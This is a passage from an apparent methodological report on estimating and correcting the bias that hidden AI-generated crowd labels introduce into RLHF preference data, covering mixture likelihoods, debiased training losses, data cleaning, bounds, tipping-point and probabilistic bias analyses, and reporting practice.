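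A single flip rate cannot describe even the first row. If people choose A 70% of the time, flipping labels can only produce a recorded rate between 30% and 70%. A recorded rate of 75% would require a flip rate of −12.5%.

Random swaps shrink the reward margin, which was the warning sign in Wu's experiments. That sign would also be missing here, because in the first row A's lead is 30% larger than it should be. A developer might take the larger margin as evidence of cleaner data.

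As with win rates, more data would not remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about labellers whose judgement shifts under stress, although that source of bias is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

### A likelihood that includes machine preferences

A better loss uses the mixture equation directly. For comparison i and worker j, it treats the probability of a recorded A as a mixture of the reward model's prediction and the machine preference rate:

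$$P(\text{label is } A) = (1-\pi_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} + \pi_j\,m_i$$

Here π with the subscript j is the share of worker j's labels that are machine-made, and m with the subscript i is how often AI models choose A in comparison i. Training would go as follows:

1. Ask the AI models that workers probably use to judge each comparison several times, with the responses in both orders, because AI judges often favour the one that comes first. The share of answers for A estimates m for that comparison.
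2. Estimate π for each worker from a detector, after correcting for its errors.
3. Keep these estimates fixed and adjust the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Each label then changes the scores as in ordinary training, but the change is multiplied by the probability that a person made the label. In the 70% example, people made 56 of every 75 recorded choices of A and 24 of every 25 choices of B, so the probabilities are 74.7% for an A and 96% for a B. With these weights, the choices of A count as 56 and the choices of B as 24, and 56 out of 80 is 70%, the true preference.

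None of the studies described here tested this likelihood on hidden machine-made labels, but older work contains related methods. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) mentions Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that gives each annotator a separate reliability weight. In that paper's notation, however, an unreliable label is the reverse of the true preference. The mixture likelihood replaces that reversal with the choice an AI model would make.

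The method needs reasonable values for π and m, but they don't have to be exact. In the example, where the true preference is 70%, different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed π | Assumed m | Estimated preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | not needed | 75.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 72.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 72.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 70.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 66.4% |

All five rows fit the recorded 75% equally well, so the developer cannot tell from the training data which is right. If π were estimated during training, a flexible reward model could fit the data with π at zero by learning the machine preferences as if they were human. The developer therefore has to estimate π from a source other than the training labels, such as planted and supervised labels.

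Using a separate π for each worker also makes better use of the data. If ten of 50 workers use AI for everything and a good detector identifies them, training can ignore their labels and keep the others at full weight. With a single π of 0.20 for everyone, training has to discount every choice that an AI model would also have made.

Workers' choices can add to the evidence about whether a particular worker uses AI. Suppose that in a set of comparisons, AI models and ordinary workers favour the same response, but AI models pick it 95% of the time and workers 70%. If a worker initially has a 20% chance of using AI for everything, picking the favoured response in 19 of 20 comparisons raises that chance to 93%. But an honest worker who happened to pick it in 18 would reach 63%. Relying heavily on this evidence would gradually remove the people who agree with AI models and bias the reward model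 against the responses those models prefer.

The likelihood makes the same two assumptions as the correction for win rates. The first is that π counts only the labels an AI decided. The second is that workers' use of AI is unrelated to what they would have chosen, which here must hold among comparisons the reward model treats as similar. If workers use AI more on long or technical comparisons, the developer can let π vary with those features as well as between workers, as long as there are enough detector data to estimate the difference.

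### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

Some newer methods keep the idea of flips but let the flip rate differ from one comparison to the next. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores that the model implicitly gives them. If p is the predicted chance that people would make the recorded choice, the probability of the recorded label is:

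$$(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p)$$

The method first trains the flip predictor using what the language model has learned early in training, then updates the predictor and the language model in turn. It needs no human validation labels, but it assumes that the chosen features explain where flips happen and that the language model is accurate enough to recognise them.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels according to a rule based on such features. They gave their flip predictor only the length features, so that it would not match the rule exactly. With 40% of labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method ranked 78.9% of clean test comparisons correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. Correcting with a single flip rate did slightly worse than no correction, at 64.0%.

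These results show that modeling where errors occur helps. However, the method still cannot represent machine-made labels that exaggerate what people prefer. Its features are averages and absolute differences, which stay the same if A and B are swapped, so the method assigns the same flip probability to a preference for A as to a preference for B. The 70% example needs two very different rates. A worker who would have chosen B has a 19% chance of being recorded as choosing A (0.20 × 0.95), while one who would have chosen A has only a 1% chance of being recorded as choosing B (0.20 × 0.05). A flip model with two rates for each comparison would give the same answer as the mixture likelihood, but the developer would again need π and m to set those rates.

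### Subtracting the measured bias

A developer with a validation subsample can avoid modelling the errors. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, designed a debiased version of direct preference optimisation for combining many declared AI labels with a few human ones. It applies the logic of prediction-powered inference to the training loss:

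$$L = \bar L_N(\text{AI labels}) - \left[\bar L_n(\text{AI labels}) - \bar L_n(\text{human labels})\right]$$

The first term is the average loss on the N comparisons with AI labels. The bracket estimates the bias as the average difference between the losses from AI and human labels on the n comparisons that have both. If another model wrote the responses in the human-labelled set, the method also weights that set's comparisons to resemble the main data.

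For hidden contamination, the recorded labels would replace the AI labels, and the supervised labels would replace the human ones. Suppose 75% of all recorded labels for one kind of comparison favour A, while in the subsample 76% of recorded labels and 71% of supervised labels do. The training target is then 75 − 76 + 71, or 70%. As with a win rate, a random subsample makes this target correct on average without any estimate of π or m. Using the method this way is an extrapolation, because Xia and colleagues built it for labels of known origin.

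In most of their experiments, the "AI labels" were the original labels with 40% flipped at random. They restored the true label on a random fifth of the comparisons. They also ran a more realistic dialogue test in which a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of comparisons. The figures below are win rates against reference responses, at the lower of the two randomness settings they tried:

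| Test | All labels treated alike | Debiased | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The debiased method recovered most of the loss from random flips and about three-fifths of the loss from a real AI judge. The second result is more relevant to machine-made labels, although a second AI model is an imperfect substitute for people.

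Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with training on only the human-labelled fifth of the data. This matters because supervised labels alone gave win-rate estimates about as precise as any combination with the recorded labels. Results for their second method, which estimates preferences without the Bradley–Terry formula, suggest that the human labels should get extra weight. On summaries, giving them more weight raised the win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%.

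The theory behind the debiased loss also implies that AI labels help most when they rarely differ from human ones. But if any two people agree on only 65% of comparisons, as in the running example, a subsample of 500 contains about 175 in which the supervised label contradicts the recorded one. On those comparisons, the two losses differ by the difference between the two responses' scores, so the correction pushes the scores in one direction with constant strength. With 10,000 recorded labels, each push is at least 20 times as strong as an ordinary label's. The pushes balance out across similar comparisons, but a large reward model could instead memorise the 175 comparisons. Short training, a penalty on extreme scores or a smaller multiplier on the recorded terms would limit this risk.

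### Removing or down-weighting suspicious labels

Developers often clean a dataset before training instead of changing the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. Some methods use GPT-4o as a judge to find labels that look wrong, while others use reward models or simple measures of data quality. Each method then either removes the suspicious comparison or reverses its label.

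Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset, and a separate reward model graded its responses. The table shows the average grades for cleaning by GPT-4o alone and by a majority vote of six reward models:

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | GPT-4o, reverse | Vote, remove | Vote, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
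| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Removing comparisons worked better than reversing labels, and the vote worked better than the single judge. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the comparisons that the vote had marked in HelpSteer2, and many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a vague question. Some of the marked labels were correct. Part of the benefit therefore came from removing poor prompts, which is unrelated to who made the label.

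For a contaminated dataset, cleaning with an AI judge can do the opposite of what the developer wants. These methods treat a label as wrong when the judge prefers the other response, so the labels they remove are those that disagree with a machine. Take 1,000 comparisons from the 70% example, and suppose that the judge is the same model that the workers used and always gives the same answer. Suppose too that people's choices are unrelated to the judge's within this group:

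| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices of A | 560 | 532 |
| Human choices of B | 240 | 12 |
| Machine choices of A | 190 | 190 |
| Machine choices of B | 10 | 10 |
| Share of labels for A | 75% | 97% |
| Share of labels that are machine-made | 20% | 27% |

The judge removes 256 human labels and no machine-made ones. Reversing the suspicious labels would be worse, because every label in the dataset would then match the judge's answer. A judge from a different company would remove some machine-made labels, and real people agree with AI judges more than this example assumes. The effect would therefore usually be smaller, but it would still tend to go in the same direction.

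The benchmark cannot show how often this happens. Yeh and Li point out that preference data have no ground truth, so they could not count the correct labels that each method removed. GPT-4o and reward models also graded the results, and they may score a model higher for having learned machine preferences. Yeh and Li did find substantial agreement between GPT-4o and people on 50 pairs of responses from one dataset. That agreement is reassuring about large differences in quality, but 50 pairs are too few to reveal a modest bias.

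Luo and colleagues use a gentler approach, reliability-weighted direct preference optimisation, which gives every label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of 1. The method lowers the weight of labels that strongly contradict the predictions, and treats a label with a weight of zero as reversed. It needs no validation labels or AI judge because it checks the labels against the model being trained.

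The method did well against random flips. Luo and colleagues used it to train a small Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained normally on clean labels in 53% to 55% of cases. With ordinary training on the flipped labels, that figure was only 46% at the lowest flip rate and 35% at the highest. The weights were much less successful at locating the flips, catching 30% to 31% of them while also marking 11% to 13% of clean comparisons. The method also beat ordinary training when no labels were flipped (52.8%), so some of its advantage must come from something other than correcting flips.

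Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can identify individual flips. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew the true preferences exactly would misclassify a fraction 1/(1 + e^|d|) of labels, where d is the true difference in score between the two responses. When people split 70 to 30 between the responses, this fraction is 30%.

Machine-made labels pose a further problem because a model trained on contaminated data will tend to agree with them. In the 70% example, 240 of the 250 labels for B are human, so if a method distrusts choices of B because most labels favour A, 96% of the labels it discounts will be from honest workers. Luo and colleagues came closest to this situation in simulations where flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The learned direction of preference was off by an average of 0.59 radians with ordinary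 training and 0.57 with their method, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct. None of the other methods they tried did much better.

Developers can avoid this by basing weights on evidence about how a worker made a label, such as window switching, instead of on what the worker chose. Asking workers to confirm suspicious choices is unlikely to work. Wu had 50 Prolific workers compare AI responses and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the response a worker had rejected as the one they had picked. Workers did not point out the swap in 91% of these cases, and in 21% their explanation drew on the swapped-in response.

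### Testing a corrected reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model on comparisons held out from the same dataset. If a fifth of the training labels are machine-generated, probably a fifth of the test labels are too. A reward model that predicts a 75% preference for A will then fit the test labels better than one that correctly predicts 70%, and the developer will reject the correction. Wu could measure the damage from swaps only because the test labels had none.

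The developer can compare the corrected and uncorrected reward models fairly on supervised labels kept out of training. Accuracy again can't distinguish them, because both rank A first. Instead, the developer can group comparisons by predicted preference and check how often people choose A in each group. In a group where the uncorrected model predicts 75% and people choose A 70% of the time, 500 supervised labels give a standard error of about 2 points, which is just enough to detect the 5-point difference.

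It is more efficient to collect supervised labels on comparisons that the corrected and uncorrected models rank differently. In these cases, the correction would change which response a language model learns to produce. If people choose A 45% of the time and contamination raises the recorded rate to 52%, the corrected model should rank B first, and people should choose B in 55% of such comparisons. Distinguishing 55% from an even split also takes about 500 labels.

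## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Some preference datasets have no logs and no way to reach the labelers. The developer has only prompts, responses, choices and perhaps worker IDs, and an outside reader may have only a published win rate. π and m are then *bias parameters*, which the analyst must assume because they cannot be estimated from the data. The analyst can still calculate which conclusions hold under every plausible assumption, and how extreme an assumption would have to be to overturn the others.

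### What the contamination share alone implies

Suppose the developer in the running example knows that 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are machine-made and that 6,000 labels favour A, but does not know how AI models choose. If all the machine-made labels favour A, people chose A in 4,000 of their 8,000 labels, or 50%. If none do, people chose A in 6,000, or 75%. The human preference rate g therefore lies between 50% and 75%. This assumes that people would have chosen A equally often on the comparisons for which workers used AI.

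Without that condition, the developer must also allow for what people would have chosen on the other 2,000 comparisons. The human labels contain between 4,000 and 6,000 choices of A. People might have chosen A in anywhere from none to all of the remaining comparisons, so the total lies between 4,000 and 8,000 out of 10,000. The range for g widens to 40–80%.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived both ranges for any observed rate q. If AI use is unrelated to people's preferences:

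$$\frac{q-\pi}{1-\pi} \;\le\; g \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\pi}$$

If workers may have used AI on any comparisons at all:

$$q-\pi \;\le\; g \;\le\; q+\pi$$

A limit below 0 is set to 0, and a limit above 1 is set to 1. The formulas still work if the developer knows only an upper bound on π, because a smaller π always gives a range inside the one computed from that bound. Horowitz and Manski also proved, in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Econometrica, 1995), that the ranges cannot be narrowed without further information. Economists use the term *partial identification* for cases like this, where the data restrict a quantity to a range without fixing its value.

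Horowitz and Manski's example closely resembles the labelling problem. In a US survey of incomes in 1989, up to 12.1% of households gave incomplete answers or none, and the Census Bureau filled the gaps with estimates. According to the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. Without trusting the estimates, they could say only that the share was between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that had answered, and between 39.4% and 63.6% among all households.

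The range for g narrows from 50%–75% to 50%–60% if the developer also assumes that AI models favour A at least as much as people do, because g then cannot exceed the observed 60%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys bounds derived under many other assumptions about the extent and type of error.

These ranges leave out sampling error. Accounting for it with the earlier interval for q (57.1% to 62.9%), which allows for clustering by worker, widens the 50–75% range to about 46–79%.

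Bounds are much less useful for comparing two systems. Suppose A and C are each compared with B, their observed win rates are 60% and 58.4%, and 20% of the labels in each dataset are contaminated. A's lead over C could then be anywhere from −38 to +42 percentage points. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the corresponding bounds for two groups with different contamination shares when the analyst can see which outcomes are contaminated. Even then, the width of the range is the sum of the two shares, which is 40 points here. To compare systems with similar win rates, a developer has to assume something about how AI models choose.

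### Tipping points

A *tipping-point analysis* starts from the conclusion and asks what would overturn it. In the running example, the conclusion is that people prefer A. With m at 0.80, the mixture equation gives g = 0.50 when:

$$\pi = \frac{q-0.50}{m-0.50} = \frac{0.10}{0.30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A's lead disappears if a third of the labels are machine-made. The tipping point depends on how strongly AI models favour A:

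| Machine preference rate for A | Contamination share at which A's lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 60% or less | none below 100% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% |

The last row is the worst case if workers used AI on typical comparisons. If they may have used it on any comparisons, typical or not, the worst case is 10%. A developer confident that π is below 10% can therefore conclude, apart from sampling error, that more people choose A than B, without knowing anything about m. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces this kind of calculation to Horowitz and Manski, who asked how much contamination would make the data uninformative, and to later work by Stoye, who applied the same idea to any claim about a quantity.

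A more general version allows for workers who use AI on unusual comparisons. Let u be the rate at which people would have chosen A on the comparisons that workers left to an AI. The bias is π(m − u), and A's lead disappears when this bias reaches ten percentage points. If people would have chosen A only 40% of the time on those comparisons, perhaps because they are harder, a contamination share of 25% is enough to erase the lead when m is 0.80.

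Allowing for sampling error also lowers the tipping point. With m at 0.80 and q at the lower end of its clustered interval, A's lead disappears at a contamination share of 24%.

The developer can judge whether a third is plausible by comparing it with published rates. It is far above the 1% to 9% that researchers found in ordinary Prolific studies, but close to the 35% they found for summarising scientific abstracts. The conclusion therefore looks safe if the labelling comparisons were quick and easy, but doubtful if they involved long technical responses. The published rates are only a rough guide, because none of those studies measured preference labels.

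Worker IDs allow a further check. If a third of the 50 workers had used AI for everything, their rates of choosing A would be near 80%, while the other workers' rates would be near 50%. With 200 labels each, chance would move most workers' rates by no more than seven points, so the two groups would be easy to see. Not finding them would be evidence against this scenario if the workers had judged similar comparisons. A third of the labels could still be machine-made, however, because every worker might have used AI a third of the time, which would put all their rates near 60%.

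The most famous argument of this kind concerned smoking. In the 1950s an influential scientist suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that the gene's associations with smoking and with lung cancer would each have to be at least as strong as the association between smoking and lung cancer. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014) point out in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* that later genetic and twin studies supported this reply. The calculation was persuasive because such a gene was so implausible. A contamination share of one third is only somewhat high, so the same kind of argument is less persuasive here.

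### Running the AI models again

A developer can recreate the source of error in its feedback data much more closely than epidemiologists usually can, by running the same comparisons through the AI models that workers probably used. An epidemiologist can't repeat a patient's attempt to remember a meal or drink a thousand times to see how often the memory is wrong.

Suppose that five models popular at the time choose A in 72%, 76%, 80%, 84% and 88% of the 10,000 comparisons. With π at 0.20, g then lies between 53% and 57%, compared with 50% to 75% when m is unknown. The tipping point is a contamination share between 26% and 45%. Lambert gives a price of less than a cent per label, so having all five models judge every comparison in both orders would cost less than $1,000.

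The range is only as reliable as the match between these models and what workers actually did. Also, m may differ on the comparisons that workers left to an AI. Calculating m separately for each topic and response length shows how much this could matter. If m stays between 72% and 88% in every group, selective use of AI cannot move it outside those limits for these models, although it can still change u.

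### Grids of assumptions

A *simple bias analysis* corrects a result once, using a single value for each bias parameter. The earlier correction with π = 0.20 and m = 0.80 was one. A *multidimensional* analysis repeats the correction for a grid of values:

| Contamination share | m = 70% | m = 80% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| 20% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 30% | 55.7% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
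| 40% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

People prefer A in nine of the twelve cells. This does not mean there is a 75% chance that they prefer A, because the analyst chose the rows and columns and has not said which are more likely.

A grid can also reveal assumptions that the data contradict. For example, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, tested software that checks brain scans for strokes caused by blocked arteries. It flagged 119 of the 201 scans that doctors had classified as showing such a stroke (a sensitivity of 59.2%) and only two of the other 1,218. Because the doctors' classification could itself be wrong, the researchers recalculated the software's sensitivity for nine combinations of the doctors' own sensitivity (95%, 97% or 99%) and specificity (97%, 99% or 99.9%).

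Six combinations were impossible because they produced negative numbers of scans. If the doctors had missed 5% of strokes, they should have missed about six among the 121 scans that the software flagged, even if every flagged scan showed a stroke. They had classified only two of the 121 as free of stroke, so their sensitivity had to be above about 98.3%. In the three remaining combinations, the software's corrected sensitivity was between 59.6% and 72.8%.

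This reasoning assumes that doctors miss strokes equally often whether or not the software flags them. But a faint stroke is probably hard for both to detect, so doctors could have missed many of the strokes that the software missed, and some of the "impossible" combinations would then be possible. The same problem arises with preference data, where a scenario may look impossible only because the analyst has assumed that AI use is unrelated to people's choices.

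### A probabilistic analysis

A *probabilistic bias analysis* replaces the grid with probability distributions, so that the analyst can treat some values as more likely than others. For a win rate, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for each bias parameter.
2. Draw one value of π and one of m.
3. Draw a value of q from its sampling distribution, to allow for random error.
4. Calculate g from the mixture equation. If it is below 0 or above 1, discard the draw and count it.
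5. Repeat many thousands of times, then report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the running example, the developer could draw π from a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 16, which takes values between 0 and 1. Its mean is 20%, the share of machine-made labels in a sample with 4 machine-made and 16 human ones, and 95% of its values lie between 6% and 40%. The developer could draw m at random from the five AI models' rates, and q from a normal distribution centred on 60% with a standard error of 1.5 points, which allows for clustering.

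One draw might give π = 0.27, m = 0.84 and q = 0.59:

$$g = \frac{0.59 - 0.27\times 0.84}{1-0.27} \approx 0.498$$

In this draw, people very slightly prefer B. Over all draws, the median for g is about 55% and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 60%. B leads in about one draw in nine. Without sampling error, the interval would be 45% to 59%, so more labels of the same kind would hardly narrow it. If anything, the interval is slightly too wide, because the clustered standard error already includes some chance variation in the number of AI users.

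Almost none of the draws here are impossible, because 60% is far from 0 and 100%. Impossible draws would occur in a one-sided category of comparisons. If 95% of recorded labels favoured A, a draw with π at 0.20 and m at 0.70 would require people to choose A 101% of the time.

The range from 37%, with every input at its least favourable value, to 62%, with every input at its most favourable, would exaggerate the uncertainty. Greenland (2014) explains in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis* that such combinations are improbable because random error is as likely to offset a bias as to add to it. In Greenland's example, on antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death, combining extremes gives an odds ratio between 0.83 and 2.29, while combining the distributions narrows the range to between 0.96 and 1.97.

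The result is a *simulation interval*. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues caution that it shows the spread of the simulated results and does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the true value. A full Bayesian analysis also updates the bias parameters from the data, so its 95% interval does have that chance, given its model and prior distributions. According to *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, the two approaches give nearly identical results when the data contain little information about the bias parameters. If the developer has only a win rate, the data contain little information about π and m.

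### Choosing the distributions

Lash and colleagues recommend basing distributions on validation data from the study itself, outside validation studies and expert judgement. They also recommend explaining why other choices were rejected. For π, the outside evidence is mostly the published rates of AI use. A developer could give more weight to studies of long or well-paid tasks. For m, most of the evidence comes from the repeated runs of AI models.

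The choice of distribution shape is also a judgement. A uniform distribution makes every value in a range equally likely and everything outside it impossible. A trapezoidal distribution has a flat middle and sloping sides, which suits an analyst who has a plausible range but no reason to favour a single value within it. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* uses this shape for the share of stressed people whose medical records mention stress, with a range of 75% to 95% and a flat middle from 80% to 90%. The paper also includes a tipping-point calculation of how much unrecorded stress the comparison group would have to contain for the observed results to fit various true effects.

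When comparing two systems, the analyst also has to decide how their bias parameters are related. If m is the same for A and C, A leads in every draw before sampling error, as in the earlier correction with a shared m. If the AI models choose A 20 points more often than they choose C, C leads whenever π exceeds 8%, which happens in 94% of draws from the same Beta distribution. The assumption about m matters more here than the exact distribution of π. A developer can measure the difference in m by running the same models on both sets of comparisons, and each draw should then take both rates from the same model.

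Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, found a similar dependence in health data. Of 11,180 Americans, 2.2% called themselves vegetarian, but 68% of those had reported eating meat or fish when asked to list everything they had eaten on one or two particular days. The researchers treated these lists as the reference and ran 100,000 simulations under each set of assumptions. The table shows the odds ratios for low bone density, where 1 means no association with a vegetarian diet:

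| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for misreporting | 1.11 | 0.76 to 1.63 |
| Same error rates with and without low bone density | 2.16 | 1.06 to 4.94 |
| Different error rates for the two groups | 1.33 | 0.45 to 3.54 |

When the correction assumed equal error rates, a vegetarian diet appeared to double the odds of low bone density. Letting the rates differ removed most of the increase, and the interval then included no association. The lists showed that the rates did differ, so the second correction is more credible, although one or two days of meals are an imperfect record of a person's diet. A developer who uses a single m for every system makes the same kind of assumption as the first correction.

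The labels can also contain other errors. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recommends first listing every assumption of the original analysis, then correcting for all plausible biases together, because they may be related or work in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of the labels in the running example are random clicks, in addition to the 20% that are machine-made. Correcting only for the clicks would raise A's share from 60% to 61.1%, and correcting only for the machine-made labels would lower it to 55%. Correcting for both gives (0.60 − 0.16 − 0.05) / 0.70, or 55.7%.

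### Do the results only repeat the assumptions?

The main objection to bias analysis is that an analyst can obtain almost any answer by choosing suitable distributions. The running example bears this out. The table uses three Beta distributions for π that are each worth 20 labels of evidence, with the same five values of m and no sampling error:

| Mean of the distribution for π | Share of draws in which people prefer B |
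|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 35% | 50% |

Published research gives some support to all three means, and the recorded win rate cannot settle which is right.

Analysts can get very different answers from the same evidence. Pakzad, Nedjat and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer*, studied 1,932 women in Tehran and found an odds ratio of 1.05 before correcting for misreported drinking. They took error rates from nine validation studies and tried three distribution shapes for those rates. The corrected odds ratio was between 1.82 and 2.29 when they assumed the same error rates for women with and without cancer, and between 1.93 and 5.67 when they let the rates differ, depending on the distribution shape and the assumed correlation between error rates.

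Part of the reason is that the error rates conflict with the data. Only 2.9% of the healthy women said that they drank. At a specificity of 92%, the average from the validation studies, about 8% of non-drinkers would falsely report drinking. Only draws with a specificity above 97.1% were possible for these women, so the results depended heavily on the exact shape of each distribution's upper end. Halil and colleagues met the same problem when they followed their grid with a probabilistic analysis in which only 15 of 50,000 draws were possible. They reported that number, treated it as evidence that their distributions fitted the data badly, and relied on the grid. A developer who has to discard most draws should revise the assumptions before trusting the interval.

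The objection is a good reason to distrust a single interval based on one set of distributions. It is a weaker reason to publish the uncorrected win rate, which also assumes either that π is exactly zero or that people and AI models choose alike. Horowitz and Manski make a similar point about estimates that ignore data errors. Without an upper limit on the share of errors, a reader cannot tell how large the bias might be.

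The analyst can also start with weak assumptions and show how much each stronger one contributes. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. In the running example, the steps are:

| Assumptions | Range for people's preference for A |
|---|---|
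| At most 20% of labels are machine-made | 40% to 80% |
| The same, and AI models choose A 72% to 88% of the time | 42% to 66% |
| The same, and AI use is unrelated to people's preferences | 53% to 60% |
| Exactly 20% are machine-made, m is 80%, and AI use is unrelated to preferences | 55% |

A reader who doubts that AI use is unrelated to preferences can rely on only the first two rows. The table can also help the developer decide where to spend money. Measuring m lowers the upper limit considerably, but the developer cannot conclude that people prefer A without evidence about which comparisons workers left to an AI.

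A bias analysis is sometimes useful because it makes a conclusion less confident. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked magnetic fields near power lines to childhood leukaemia, and pooled estimates put the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3. Some groups called for moving power lines. Lash and colleagues describe a probabilistic bias analysis whose intervals were more credible than the pooled one and easily included both no effect and effects too large to fit the disease statistics. The analysis showed that the evidence was weaker than the narrow pooled interval implied, though it didn't settle whether the fields were harmful.

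### Available software

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues found 17 software tools for analyzing mismeasured data in this way. The R package *episensr* performs both grid and probabilistic analyses, and filters out impossible results with an explanatory message. The web tool *apisensr* offers similar analyses without programming. *BayesSenMC* does Bayesian analysis, and *multibias* can correct for several biases at once. Of the 17, only *mgee2* handles misclassified variables with more than two categories, so preference data with ties or graded answers will usually need custom code.

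Most of these tools expect a sensitivity and a specificity instead of π and m. If an AI model's choice is unrelated to what the worker would have chosen, the conversion is:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1-\pi(1-m), \qquad \text{specificity} = 1-\pi m$$

In the running example, this gives 0.96 and 0.84. The developer should draw π and m and convert each pair to sensitivity and specificity, because drawing sensitivity and specificity separately could imply combinations of π and m that the developer considers implausible. For a single win rate, writing a short script for the five steps above is simpler than using a package.

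An outside reader can do much of this analysis without the original labels. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* reports bias analyses of published results on two weedkillers and cancer, done without individual records. Someone who reads that 60% of labellers preferred a new model can similarly calculate the bounds and the tipping point, but needs the prompts and responses to measure m.

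### What to report

Lash and colleagues consider a bias analysis essential when a study recommends a decision that plausible biases could change. Choosing which of two models to release is such a decision if the win rate is close. Adapted to feedback data, their advice suggests that a report should state:

- the quantity that the labels should measure, the recorded result, and the numbers of labels and workers;
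- the values or distributions for π, the evidence for them, and the reasons for rejecting alternatives;
- which AI models supplied the estimates of m, with their versions and prompts, and the results for each system;
- whether the analysis assumes that AI use is unrelated to people's preferences, and whether π and m may differ between systems;
- the bounds without any assumption about m, and the contamination share at which the conclusion changes;
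- one calculation in full, and the code for the rest;
- the number of draws, the number discarded as impossible, and the intervals with and without sampling error;
- the results under at least one other reasonable set of distributions;
- whether the original conclusion still holds, and under which of these assumptions it fails.
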